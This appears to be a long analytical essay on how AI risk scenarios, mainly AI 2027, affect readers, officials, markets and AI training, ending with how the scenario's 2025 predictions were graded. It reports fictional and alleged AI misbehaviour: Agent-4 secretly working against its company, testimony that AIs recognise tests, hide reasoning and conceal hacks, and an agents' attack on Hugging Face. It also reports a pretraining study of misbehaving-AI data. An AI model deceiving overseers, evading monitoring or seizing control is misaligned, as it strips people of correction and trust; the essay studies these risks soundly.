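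People who wrote their own scenario felt closer to the risk than people who read one, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means the average writer felt closer to the risk than about 64 per cent of the readers. The writers also felt closer to it than people who wrote about something unrelated, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations. The second experiment compares writing with reading more fairly, because in the first the readers were given a hopeful story about what science can do, while the writers imagined what happens when the money runs out.

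Absorption in the story, known as transportation, mattered less than the story's connection to the participant's life. When the researchers pooled both experiments, the sense of closeness to the risk accounted for most of the software's indirect effect on people's attitudes to policy. Transportation added a little, but only among people who already felt closer to the risk. These figures are correlations, because the experiments did not randomly assign people to feel close or absorbed, but they suggest that a gripping scenario about events in Washington and Beijing may be less persuasive than a duller one about the reader's own job.

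Participants' comments also show that some details can make a story less believable, although experiments on the conjunction fallacy found that an added detail can make a story seem more probable. In the first experiment, the 14-month wait was the second most common subject of both praise and complaints. Some participants thought such a long wait was unrealistic, and others accepted the wait but not that science funding had caused it. In the second experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable".

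A specific claim helps readers picture a scenario, but it also gives them something to reject. *AI 2027* runs this risk on almost every page. But complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, where the writing changed attitudes more, so a story can evidently persuade many people even if others find it absurd.

### Near dates

If closeness in general makes people worry, a near date should worry them more than a distant one. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 on 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in a wide range of jobs, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A fourth group received no date.

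UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that forecasts with nearer dates generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs to AI. When the researchers combined the groups that read the three forecasts, they found that reading a forecast did raise concern. A second UC Merced account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry by itself. The researchers suggest that this date may have seemed more credible than a claim that disruption was about to happen.

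The explanation is a guess, because the difference between a significant result for 2060 and an insignificant one for 2026 may be partly chance. It would still fit the complaints about the 14-month wait. An early date in a scenario makes the danger more urgent to readers who believe it, but gives other readers a reason to stop believing.

Participants in this experiment read a forecast rather than a story. *AI 2027* explains at length how the world could change so much by its date, which might make an early date more credible than a bare statement that experts expect it would. Job losses are also a familiar worry, and people may already have firm views about them.

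### Do catastrophes distract from present harms?

Critics often say that stories about existential risk distract the public from harms that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They varied how they presented AI's risks in three online experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research initiative on digitalisation.

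People who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes adds that participants consistently prioritized current threats such as bias, misinformation and job loss. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich news release that public debate should not treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives.

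With a sample of this size, the result is strong evidence that individual readers don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between risks. It is much weaker evidence about institutions. A person can worry about both extinction and biased hiring software, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so hearings on one leave room for fewer on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential programmes for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

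### Estimates of probability

Very few researchers have asked readers to estimate the probability of catastrophe, although a change in that estimate is the effect most relevant to forecasting. The clearest numbers come from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

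*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

That rise was smaller than it looks. Participants chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one, from 40–60 per cent to 60–80 per cent. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range afterwards, 6 chose a lower one and 54 did not change their answer.

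The survey had no control group, so some of the rise may come from people feeling they ought to have been persuaded, although their answers were anonymous. Of the 129 people who completed the first survey, 40 did not complete the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who did. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded. Because the event was a talk with arguments on both sides, it is weak evidence about scenarios.

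Prior knowledge made a large difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised it and 2 lowered it. Ashkinaze and colleagues found a similar pattern for attitudes to science funding. Among people who knew little about the topic, writing a scenario changed attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations compared with reading the story about the girl. Among the rest, it made almost no difference.

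Both results fit the idea that a story helps most when it describes a route to harm that the reader had not considered. They fit equally well with the idea that newcomers cannot yet see what is wrong with an argument. After about an hour, the newcomers at Harvard had also become more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. They may have learned something, but people also tend to become more confident in a possibility just by imagining it.

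Other measures of belief are even rarer. Menon and Zhang asked when jobs would disappear, and their participants barely changed their answers. In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, 42 people estimated the chances of cooperation between the United States and China, about half of them after reading about a crisis. None of these researchers could check whether the new estimates were better than the old ones.

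### Noticing more kinds of harm

None of these researchers directly tested how well readers understood a threat model. Hou and colleagues quizzed people on each article, but only to exclude those who had not read carefully.

The closest evidence comes from healthcare. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, asked 45 people to fill in a form describing the uses, benefits and possible harms of an AI system. One group did this without help. Another first read five-sentence stories, written by a language model, about how such a system might help or harm its users. A third discussed stories with simulated experts before filling in the form.

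The researchers sorted the harms that people listed into 17 types. In the group without stories, three types made up 79 per cent of the answers: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and violations of privacy. The other groups spread their answers more widely. Some types, including cultural and political harms, came up only in the group that had a discussion.

Zhao and colleagues measured this spread with Shannon entropy, which is zero when every answer is of the same type and rises as the answers become more evenly divided. If *p* is the share of answers in each type, entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all types. It was 2.33 without stories, 2.93 with stories alone and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each figure gives the number of equally common types of harm that would produce the same entropy, which is 5 without stories, 7.6 with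 stories alone and 13 with stories and discussion.

Discussion therefore seems to have helped at least as much as the stories did, though the simulated experts may have supplied some of the extra ideas. The groups were also small, most participants had technical backgrounds, and the two people who sorted the answers agreed only moderately. Stories broadened the list of benefits in the same way, so they did not simply make people gloomier.

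Like the Stanford doctors, people had overlooked possibilities until something brought them to mind. But a longer list of harms may include some that will never happen, and the researchers did not ask how likely each one was. They also used several short stories about different problems. A single long scenario might instead focus the reader's attention on one route to disaster.

The comments on the As-If Machine show that a personal story sometimes helps people understand an issue and sometimes doesn't. About a third of the positive comments on the satellite experiment came from people who had discovered that they depended on satellites, often for card payments, and so could be affected by an attack. But about a sixth of the negative comments said that the story described disruption without explaining how an attack had caused it or what policy could prevent it. In the science-funding experiment,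 some people became so interested in their own medical troubles that they stopped thinking about funding. Writers who follow the advice to make risks personal may lose the causal explanation that a scenario is supposed to provide.

### From concern to action

None of these experiments recorded whether people acted afterwards, such as by writing to a politician or giving money. The closest measures are people's opinions about policy and how they say they would vote, which do not reliably change when their concern about AI does.

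The As-If Machine made people feel equally close to both risks, but it changed their policy views much more for one than for the other. Compared with reading a story, writing one changed attitudes to satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations and attitudes to science funding by 0.16. Compared with unrelated writing, the changes were 0.67 and a statistically insignificant 0.10. In the satellite experiment, people also became more willing to vote against a candidate who had cut the relevant funding.

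Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that people already had firmer views about science funding than about satellite security. The news had covered science funding about 30 times as much over the previous two years, and participants' political ideology better predicted their opinions of it. If so, stories about AI may have influenced policy views more when few people had thought about the subject than they will once it has become a party-political issue. But the two experiments used different questions to measure attitudes, which may explain part of the gap.

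Menon and Zhang found that greater concern about unemployment did not increase support for retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation. A larger body of research has likewise found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies against it. In Engagious' first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. These included requiring companies to have a "kill switch" that turns off an AI in a crisis and to report dangerous incidents. Campaigners who want such laws may therefore gain little by frightening people who already support them.

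Scenarios may have more effect by moving AI up the public's list of priorities than by making more people worried about it. Trippenbach and colleagues report that about 60 per cent of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet in a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. A scenario could matter politically by raising AI in that ranking, even if the number of worried people stayed the same, but a survey question about concern would not detect this change.

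It is also unclear how long any of the effects last, because none of these studies questioned the same people again a month later. Hou and colleagues measured opinions in a single session, which took 38 minutes on average. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the writing task, and Kestin and Soares surveyed people at the event itself. Menon and Zhang's survey could not follow people over time either. The effects of vivid stories might fade faster than those of arguments because readers forget the details, or last longer because a story is easier to remember than a number.

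### The missing comparison

The closest thing to a randomised test of an AI scenario is part of a survey in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field invited 1,090 people with experience of machine learning, and 111 took part. The survey software randomly assigned each participant one of four texts to read. One was an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose for its vivid near-future scenario. The others were an argument about AI safety by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Before and after reading, participants rated statements such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about".

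This design could separate the effect of a scenario from that of an argument, which none of the other experiments can do. But with 111 participants, there were fewer than 30 per text. Groups of that size give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is larger than any of the As-If Machine's effects on attitudes compared with reading a story. The texts differed in author, age and subject as well as in form.

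To isolate the effect of the narrative form, researchers would have to keep the claims the same. One group could read *AI 2027*, a second its authors' probability distributions with a summary of their reasons, and a third something unrelated. Everyone could then divide 100 per cent among several possible futures, including ones in which AI progress stalls, to show whether the story had raised only the estimate for its own ending or others as well. They could also explain in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe and what would prevent it, which would show whether they had learned the threat model or just remembered the plot.

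Such an experiment would be expensive. If the scenario's advantage over the distribution were 0.16 standard deviations, as in the science-funding experiment, each group would need about 600 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The first group would also have to finish a text far longer than the vignettes researchers usually pay people to read.

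## What followed when scenarios reached officials, companies and markets

Millions of people have come across *AI 2027* outside any experiment. Counting them is fairly easy, but finding someone who made a different decision because of the scenario is much harder.

### The audience for AI 2027

According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched an interview about it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They also appeared on *Hard Fork*, a New York Times technology podcast, and on the show of Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. They gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Lifland told the podcast AXRP that the response was around the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

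Video reached a much larger audience. In 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on using their careers to do good, released an adaptation called *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*. It had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views, but the video had 8.9 million by December, and 80,000 Hours later reported more than 10 million. Including staff time, the video cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. The average view lasted about nine and a half minutes, or 29 per cent of the video.

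The subject seems to attract viewers whoever presents it. 80,000 Hours notes that a BBC version was also unusually successful, and that another YouTuber's video on the scenario did about eight times as well as her average. The nonprofit's next video, about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had 2.7 million views by December, although it had been out for three months less than the scenario video. Viewers watched a larger proportion of it, 35 per cent on average, but shared it less often.

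80,000 Hours admits it has no good data on who watches its videos or whether they change anyone's behaviour. It wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but has not decided what they should do.

The story also changed as others retold it. BBC World Service's *AI2027* (2025) is an eight-minute video with scenes made by generative AI. Its description calls the scenario a research paper predicting that AI will go rogue in 2027 and cause human extinction within a decade. People who know the story only from that sentence have heard one of its two endings presented as a firm forecast. Kokotajlo told Sun that readers sometimes think his group is more confident than it is, but that most do not. He said this only a few months after publication and was probably thinking of people who had read the text.

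Lifland told AXRP that the title made more people focus on the year than he had expected. Some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the authors' median. He still thinks many readers changed their minds in the right direction by realizing that AI could advance very quickly.

### The arguments it started

Alexander had hoped that people who disagreed with the scenario would say exactly why, and some did. Steve Newman, in a reply that Kokotajlo and colleagues discuss, called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slowest part of a process limits how much faster the whole can become. If AI cannot speed up 1 per cent of the work at all, the whole process can never run more than 100 times faster, even if everything else takes no time. In Newman's reading, the authors expected AI to speed up AI research about 250 times, which would be possible only if almost no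 part of the work lagged behind.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that an AI better than the best researchers at every task leaves nothing that only humans can do. The remaining limit would be the computing power needed to run experiments, so he thought Newman should have argued about that. Greenblatt guesses that much better judgement about which experiments to run could make the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. The authors endorsed his response, but their December 2025 model forecast superhuman programming several years later than their old one. They attributed about one year of that delay to the computing power that experiments need, so Newman was right to look for a bottleneck, though he did not argue for this one.

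In the slowdown ending, the safety team catches Agent-4 working against the company, and the committee cuts off the memory through which its copies communicate. Wei Dai asked why such a capable AI would not notice what was coming and fight back. Kokotajlo called this a good objection, which he had considered before publication without changing the story. He suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at research but poor at corporate politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. He also said that readers could take the objection as a reason to find the slowdown ending less plausible.

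Anton Leicht raised the broader difficulty that AI progress may slow as AI becomes more important. Start-ups turn into cautious corporations, customers use computing power that could have gone into research, and the public objects. The authors answered that in their story most of the crucial development happens in private within about a year, and that private demonstrations would keep investors paying for that long. Leicht had expected this answer and doubted that investors and governments would keep increasing their support without seeing successful products.

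These exchanges are good evidence that a detailed story can draw out specific disagreements. Dai, for example, could not have asked his question if he had been given only a probability distribution. But Lifland was disappointed that so much attention led to so little high-quality follow-up work. A few people wrote alternative scenarios, but he found them less exciting than he had hoped. In one of them, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

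### Officials who read it or heard about it

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, whom Douthat had recently interviewed on his podcast, *Interesting Times*. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know. He worried that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

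Vance turned quickly to the race with China but did not reject a pause outright, so someone who wanted the scenario to make officials take a pause seriously could be either disappointed or encouraged. Both reactions depend on what he would have said if he had never read *AI 2027*, which nobody knows. He did not need the scenario to think of the objection about China, because Washington had been treating new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade.

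Showing that a scenario changed an official's decision would require evidence that the official held one position on a specific matter before reading it, such as whether companies must report dangerous incidents, and another afterwards. A memo, speech or draft bill would also have to include a reason that plausibly came from the story. The case would be stronger if colleagues who saw the same news but had not read the scenario kept their old position. Citing *AI 2027* is weaker evidence, because politicians often cite whatever supports a view they already have. Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that *The Day After* influenced nuclear policy needs similar support, since millions of people can watch a film shortly before a policy changes without the film causing the change.

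Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, at a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the spoken version published by Kokotajlo (2026), does not mention *AI 2027* but contains much of its threat model. He told senators that companies are racing to automate AI research, and guessed that there is about a 50 per cent chance they will succeed by the end of 2028. Humans would then, he said, be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, and would depend on explanations written by those AIs.

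His evidence was different from the story's. He described the real attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who says he barely looks at raw code any more. He argued that misbehaviour is becoming harder to detect because AIs increasingly recognise when people are testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done. He asked for more openness from AI companies and for limits on the computing power they use for AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power this way, and suggested 10 per cent as an example of a lower share.

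The attack probably explains the hearing better than any scenario does. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the attack loomed over the whole session, and that senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Josh Hawley, the chairman, mainly wanted companies to be liable for harm their systems cause. Several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, which Chris Painter, the president of METR, had also requested. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. If Congress passes a reporting law, it will be difficult to tell how much credit Kokotajlo deserves, and harder still to tell how much is due to the story he published 18 months earlier.

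Kokotajlo also spoke by video at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that another witness was Jacob Coxon, who had become known by resigning from Anthropic the month before. Kokotajlo had also left a leading company over safety, so he might have been invited even without *AI 2027*. The scenario made him much better known and very likely helped, but an invitation to speak shows only that he was getting attention.

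In Congress, too, attention to AI has outpaced decisions. In early September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described a week of alarming AI news during which the Senate was on its summer break and politicians were busy with other things. Two members did announce a bill to ban superintelligence. The AI Futures Project had expected the public to give AI a low priority. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted that only 4 per cent of Americans would name AI the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll, and noted that climate change had just received 1 per cent.

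Some readers may have changed careers, a decision that is easier to trace. Lifland told AXRP that many people are now entering AI safety because of *AI 2027*, and that they probably have a clearer threat model than they would have got elsewhere. He gave no figures, but AI safety training organisations could easily ask applicants what first interested them in the field and what they would otherwise have done.

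### The Citrini scenario and the stock market

Investors frightened by a story can act on it within hours, and the effect shows in share prices. In February 2026 Citrini Research, a small firm, and its co-author Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a 7,000-word scenario dated June 2028. In it, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026), AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who can no longer afford to spend as they did. Citrini and Shah wrote that the scenario was not a prediction, and they hoped it would prepare readers for improbable but severe outcomes.

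The essay came out on a Sunday, and the next day the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by more than 800 points. According to *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026), many companies named in the essay did badly, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9 per cent. TheStreet, a financial news site, called the essay the primary reason for the selling. Bloomberg wrote more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

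Tariffs were another obvious cause. The Supreme Court had ruled that many of President Trump's tariffs were illegal, and he had responded by announcing a new global rate of 10 per cent and raising it to 15 per cent within hours. Fortune (2026) blamed both the tariffs and the essay. A second article in TheStreet described the trouble over tariffs as a first blow and attributed the real damage to fears about AI.

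The pattern of losses suggests that fear of AI contributed. Software shares fell by 3.82 per cent as a group, while retailers and drug companies held up well. Confusion over tariffs would not easily explain why investors sold software companies but kept retailers that import their goods. But the fear of AI did not necessarily come from the essay. A week earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported a "wipeout" in software shares because investors worried that language models would replace the companies' products.

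The timing is also ambiguous. Sosnick (2026) observed in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, a note written that Monday, that the S&P 500, a broader index, opened almost unchanged and rose briefly before it fell. The essay was already public by then, so it did not cause an immediate rush to sell. However, it was still spreading among traders during the day, which would fit a slower reaction.

Researchers could learn more by comparing companies that the essay named with similar companies that it did not, after adjusting for how each had performed in the previous weeks. If the named companies fell much further, the essay probably contributed. Even this would not be conclusive, because the essay presumably named companies that already looked vulnerable to AI.

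FXStreet (2026) argued that the essay only reminded traders of something they already knew. It could still have affected prices, because a trader who thinks a story is absurd may sell if she expects other traders to believe it and drive the price down. A widely read scenario can therefore change what people do without changing their own view of the future, and a price fall shows little about whether the scenario is plausible. By Thursday, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported a rebuttal from the large trading firm, which accused those alarmed by the essay of ignoring basic economics.

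### Helping to cause what it describes

Like the trader, an American official who doubts that superintelligence is near may still want to race towards it if she thinks Chinese officials believe it is near. Critics of *AI 2027* worry that the scenario encourages this reasoning and so makes its own bad ending more likely.

Marcus expects stories about imminent superintelligence to do damage. He thinks they are practically marketing material for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which need investors to believe in it. He also expects them to increase the fears of hawks in the United States and China, who will then give these companies more money and power and spend less on making AI safe. He adds that a sense of urgency favours short-term measures, such as restricting exports to China, over long-term research into AI that people can control more easily. He would prefer an international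 research project on AI safety, and complains that the scenario leaves out the possibility of working with China.

The plot partly supports Marcus. Much of the suspense depends on China being close behind. Lifland confirmed to AXRP that the Chinese AI has the wrong goals in both endings, while the American one turns out well in the slowdown ending. Readers could easily conclude that America has to win for humanity to survive. In the slowdown ending, the president also uses emergency powers to shut down the AI projects of OpenBrain's American rivals and give OpenBrain most of their computing power, an outcome any leading company would welcome. Marcus overlooks that both endings include a deal between the United States and China, but by then superintelligent AIs are managing the negotiations. Neither ending shows the two governments cooperating early enough to avoid the race.

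Sun summarises a different criticism from Saffron Huang and others, who argue that the scenario hides how much power people have to change course and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. Marcus agrees that frightening people with superintelligence makes it appear unstoppable, and achievable only by today's companies. If citizens believe this, they may not bother to demand anything else.

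Even with two endings, the story can seem to present the future as fixed, because the endings separate only when a committee of executives and officials votes, and ordinary people have little to do with the result. A reader could conclude that the outcome depends on ten people. Branches by other writers could correct this, and Kokotajlo especially wanted optimists at AI companies to explain how everything would turn out well, but most of the audience has only the original two endings.

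*AI 2027* says in a footnote that it is not an attempt to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that its authors hope the events it describes will not happen. A company can still quote a warning to support the thing it warns against. Kokotajlo accepts this, and told Sun that AI companies will probably use the scenario to raise money and to excuse cutting corners on safety by pointing to China or a less careful competitor. He called this a serious concern that keeps him up at night "a bit".

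He replied that companies would do the same things without *AI 2027* and would find another justification. He also argued that people cannot avoid a danger they have not heard of, and compared keeping quiet to noticing that a bus is heading for a cliff and telling nobody, in case the driver accelerates.

There is some evidence for his first reply. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention that when the scenario appeared, investors already valued Safe Superintelligence at $30 billion, although it had never made a product. Those investors evidently did not need a story by Kokotajlo to persuade them. His argument is weaker for governments, which had committed themselves less firmly. It also fits poorly with his hopes for the scenario, because if *AI 2027* is too minor to affect what companies do, he needs some reason to think it can affect the public or officials. He could answer that companies have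 already chosen their course and most other people have not. But a story about a race with China might push those undecided people in the wrong direction.

The Citrini episode complicates the idea that dramatic stories about AI are good for business. Its scenario assumed that AI would become extremely capable, and investors sold shares in companies that AI might replace, though possibly not because of the scenario. That money could still have gone to AI developers. Testing Marcus's claim would mean finding out whether investors or officials who had read *AI 2027* later gave AI companies more money or looser rules than similar people who had not.

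### A crisis story and expectations of cooperation

A pilot experiment touches on one part of this dispute, whether imagining a conflict with China makes cooperation seem hopeless. The researcher recruited 42 people from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. About half first read a scenario in which they were the American president and had to decide whether to order an attack on China. In the scenario, China's AI has started to improve itself rapidly, China will soon hand over control of its systems, including its military, to the AI, and every adviser recommends attacking immediately. All participants then estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China in the next 100 years.

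Those who read the crisis gave higher estimates for all four kinds of cooperation.

| Event in the next 100 years | Without the crisis | After reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspection of AI laboratories and datacentres | 23% | 28% |
| Robust mutual pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

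A test that combined the four answers gave a p-value of 0.040, so differences this large would be fairly unusual if the crisis had no effect. But each group had only 21 people. If individual estimates typically varied by 25 percentage points around their average, the difference between two group averages would have a margin of error of about 15 points either way, which is more than the largest difference observed, 9 points. The same people gave all four answers, so the four increases are not independent evidence.

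Even a reliable result would be hard to interpret. Readers may have expected more cooperation because they saw in the crisis how badly both countries needed it, or because they had just considered a war and wanted an alternative. Thirty-eight per cent of them ordered the attack, but nobody asked the other group, so the experiment cannot show whether the story made people more willing to fight. It also measured what forum readers expected governments to do over a century, whereas Marcus worries about what officials will do in the next few years.

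### AI models that learn from stories about AI

Scenarios may also affect AI models themselves, because companies train language models on enormous collections of text that include stories in which AIs deceive people and seize power. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. If most texts about powerful AIs describe them as treacherous, the model may learn to associate being an AI with treachery. Some of that association could remain after developers train the model to act as an AI assistant. In *forecasts vs. fiction*, Sun raises the possibility that Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely, under the name Sydney, because it had learned from fiction about strange chatbots. Models that learn from *AI 2027* might likewise treat a takeover as expected behavior for an AI.

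Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the general idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and varied how much of the training text described AIs behaving badly or well. Adding artificial documents about misbehaving AIs made the models more likely to choose harmful actions in tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs had a larger effect, reducing the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Further training to turn the models into assistants weakened these differences but did not remove them.

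The experiment is much better evidence than Sydney's behaviour, which could have had many causes, because the researchers controlled each model's training data. It supports the claim that writing about AI can influence how AI behaves, but it does not show that *AI 2027* has done so. The researchers added large numbers of documents, while a single scenario is a tiny part of a modern training set, even with all the articles and comments about it. The models were also small by current standards, and answering test questions about an imagined situation is different from plotting against a company for months.

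Kokotajlo had answered this worry before the experiment. He told Sun that if reading stories about takeovers would make a company's AI take over, the company understands its system so poorly that something else would probably go wrong. He compared it to finding raccoons in a rocket's machinery. The engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still should not board. In his view, developers should likewise remove *AI 2027* from the training data and still distrust the AI.

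This is a good reason not to rely on cleaner data for safety, but the danger need not be all or nothing. Stories might make a mostly reliable AI slightly worse, or make its faults harder to train away. Removing the stories from the training data would then be worthwhile, even though other safeguards matter more. Developers can filter the scenarios out or add many more examples of AIs that behave well, without asking anyone to stop writing. In the experiment, adding examples made the larger difference.

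## What happens when a scenario's dates arrive

By early 2026, people could check what *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025, and several, including its authors, were scoring those predictions. The results depend a good deal on the scoring method.

### How the authors grade AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo assessed the scenario's numerical predictions separately from its descriptions. For each number, they estimated a "pace of progress", where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast.

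OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's reached that figure in October. The growth took about six months instead of about two, so it happened at roughly one-third of the story's pace. A grader who simply marked the June figure wrong would not distinguish a company that grew late from one that did not grow.

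The story's other numbers varied in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current income projected over a full year, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. In the story, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best real model reached only 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13.

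Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results within each category, such as computing power, and then across categories. Depending on the type of average, this put progress at 58 to 66 per cent of the story's pace, which they summarise as roughly 65 per cent. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. They prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and they care more about what AI can do with it. Their preference is reasonable, and it makes their own forecast look worse, but the result depends almost as much on the choice of average as on what happened.

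The team also uses the pace to calculate new dates. In the story, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the same events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Because the team expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, it moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

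This calculation assumes that a scenario that overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 will overestimate it by the same proportion in 2027. But only the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, so its accuracy for 2025 is weak evidence of its accuracy for 2027.

Sometimes it is unclear what the authors had predicted. METR's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical April 2025 model run in which superhuman coders arrive on the story's schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous curve that the group had shared at the time. The forecast was almost exactly right or much too fast, depending on which version one grades.

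The score for how much AI speeds up research on AI software is even easier to misread. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this score was very low mainly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. Suppose, using invented figures, that the team had thought AI made research 1.2 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 1.4 times as fast by the end of the year, but later decided the true figures were 1.05 and 1.2. Measured against the published forecast, AI would have made no progress, because it would only have reached the forecast's starting level. But the speedup would have grown by 0.15, three-quarters of the predicted 0.2.

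Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of AI 2027's descriptions of 2025 to be on pace. Companies did advertise AI agents as personal assistants, few people used them, and programming agents caught on much faster. Some of the successes were safe guesses, and the AI Futures Project admits that its account of how companies train models was already true at publication. Other predictions missed. For example, the scenario puts OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind, but the team estimates that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most. The scenario also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and one reader complained that it didn't say how often.

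### The second grading

The team graded the story again in August 2026. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, events were now moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75 per cent for his own forecast. He calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60 per cent.

The rise from 65 to 75 per cent does not necessarily mean that AI had sped up, because the team had also changed which predictions it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the bad miss on SWE-bench, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Removing old predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but not for judging how good the forecast was.

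The largest error was about public opinion. The team had expected a growing share of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem, but the survey they had chosen showed no increase. They wondered whether the survey was a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. A reader replied that the survey deserved more trust because the team was judging by the people they meet, who are unusually interested in AI. A team member agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more than the team's impressions.

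The team also considered leaving public opinion out of the average, because the pace of AI progress does not depend on whether people have noticed it. Leaving it out is sensible if the average is only meant to produce a date. But *AI 2027* also makes claims about politics, and readers judging how well its authors understand politics need to see that the public opinion prediction missed.

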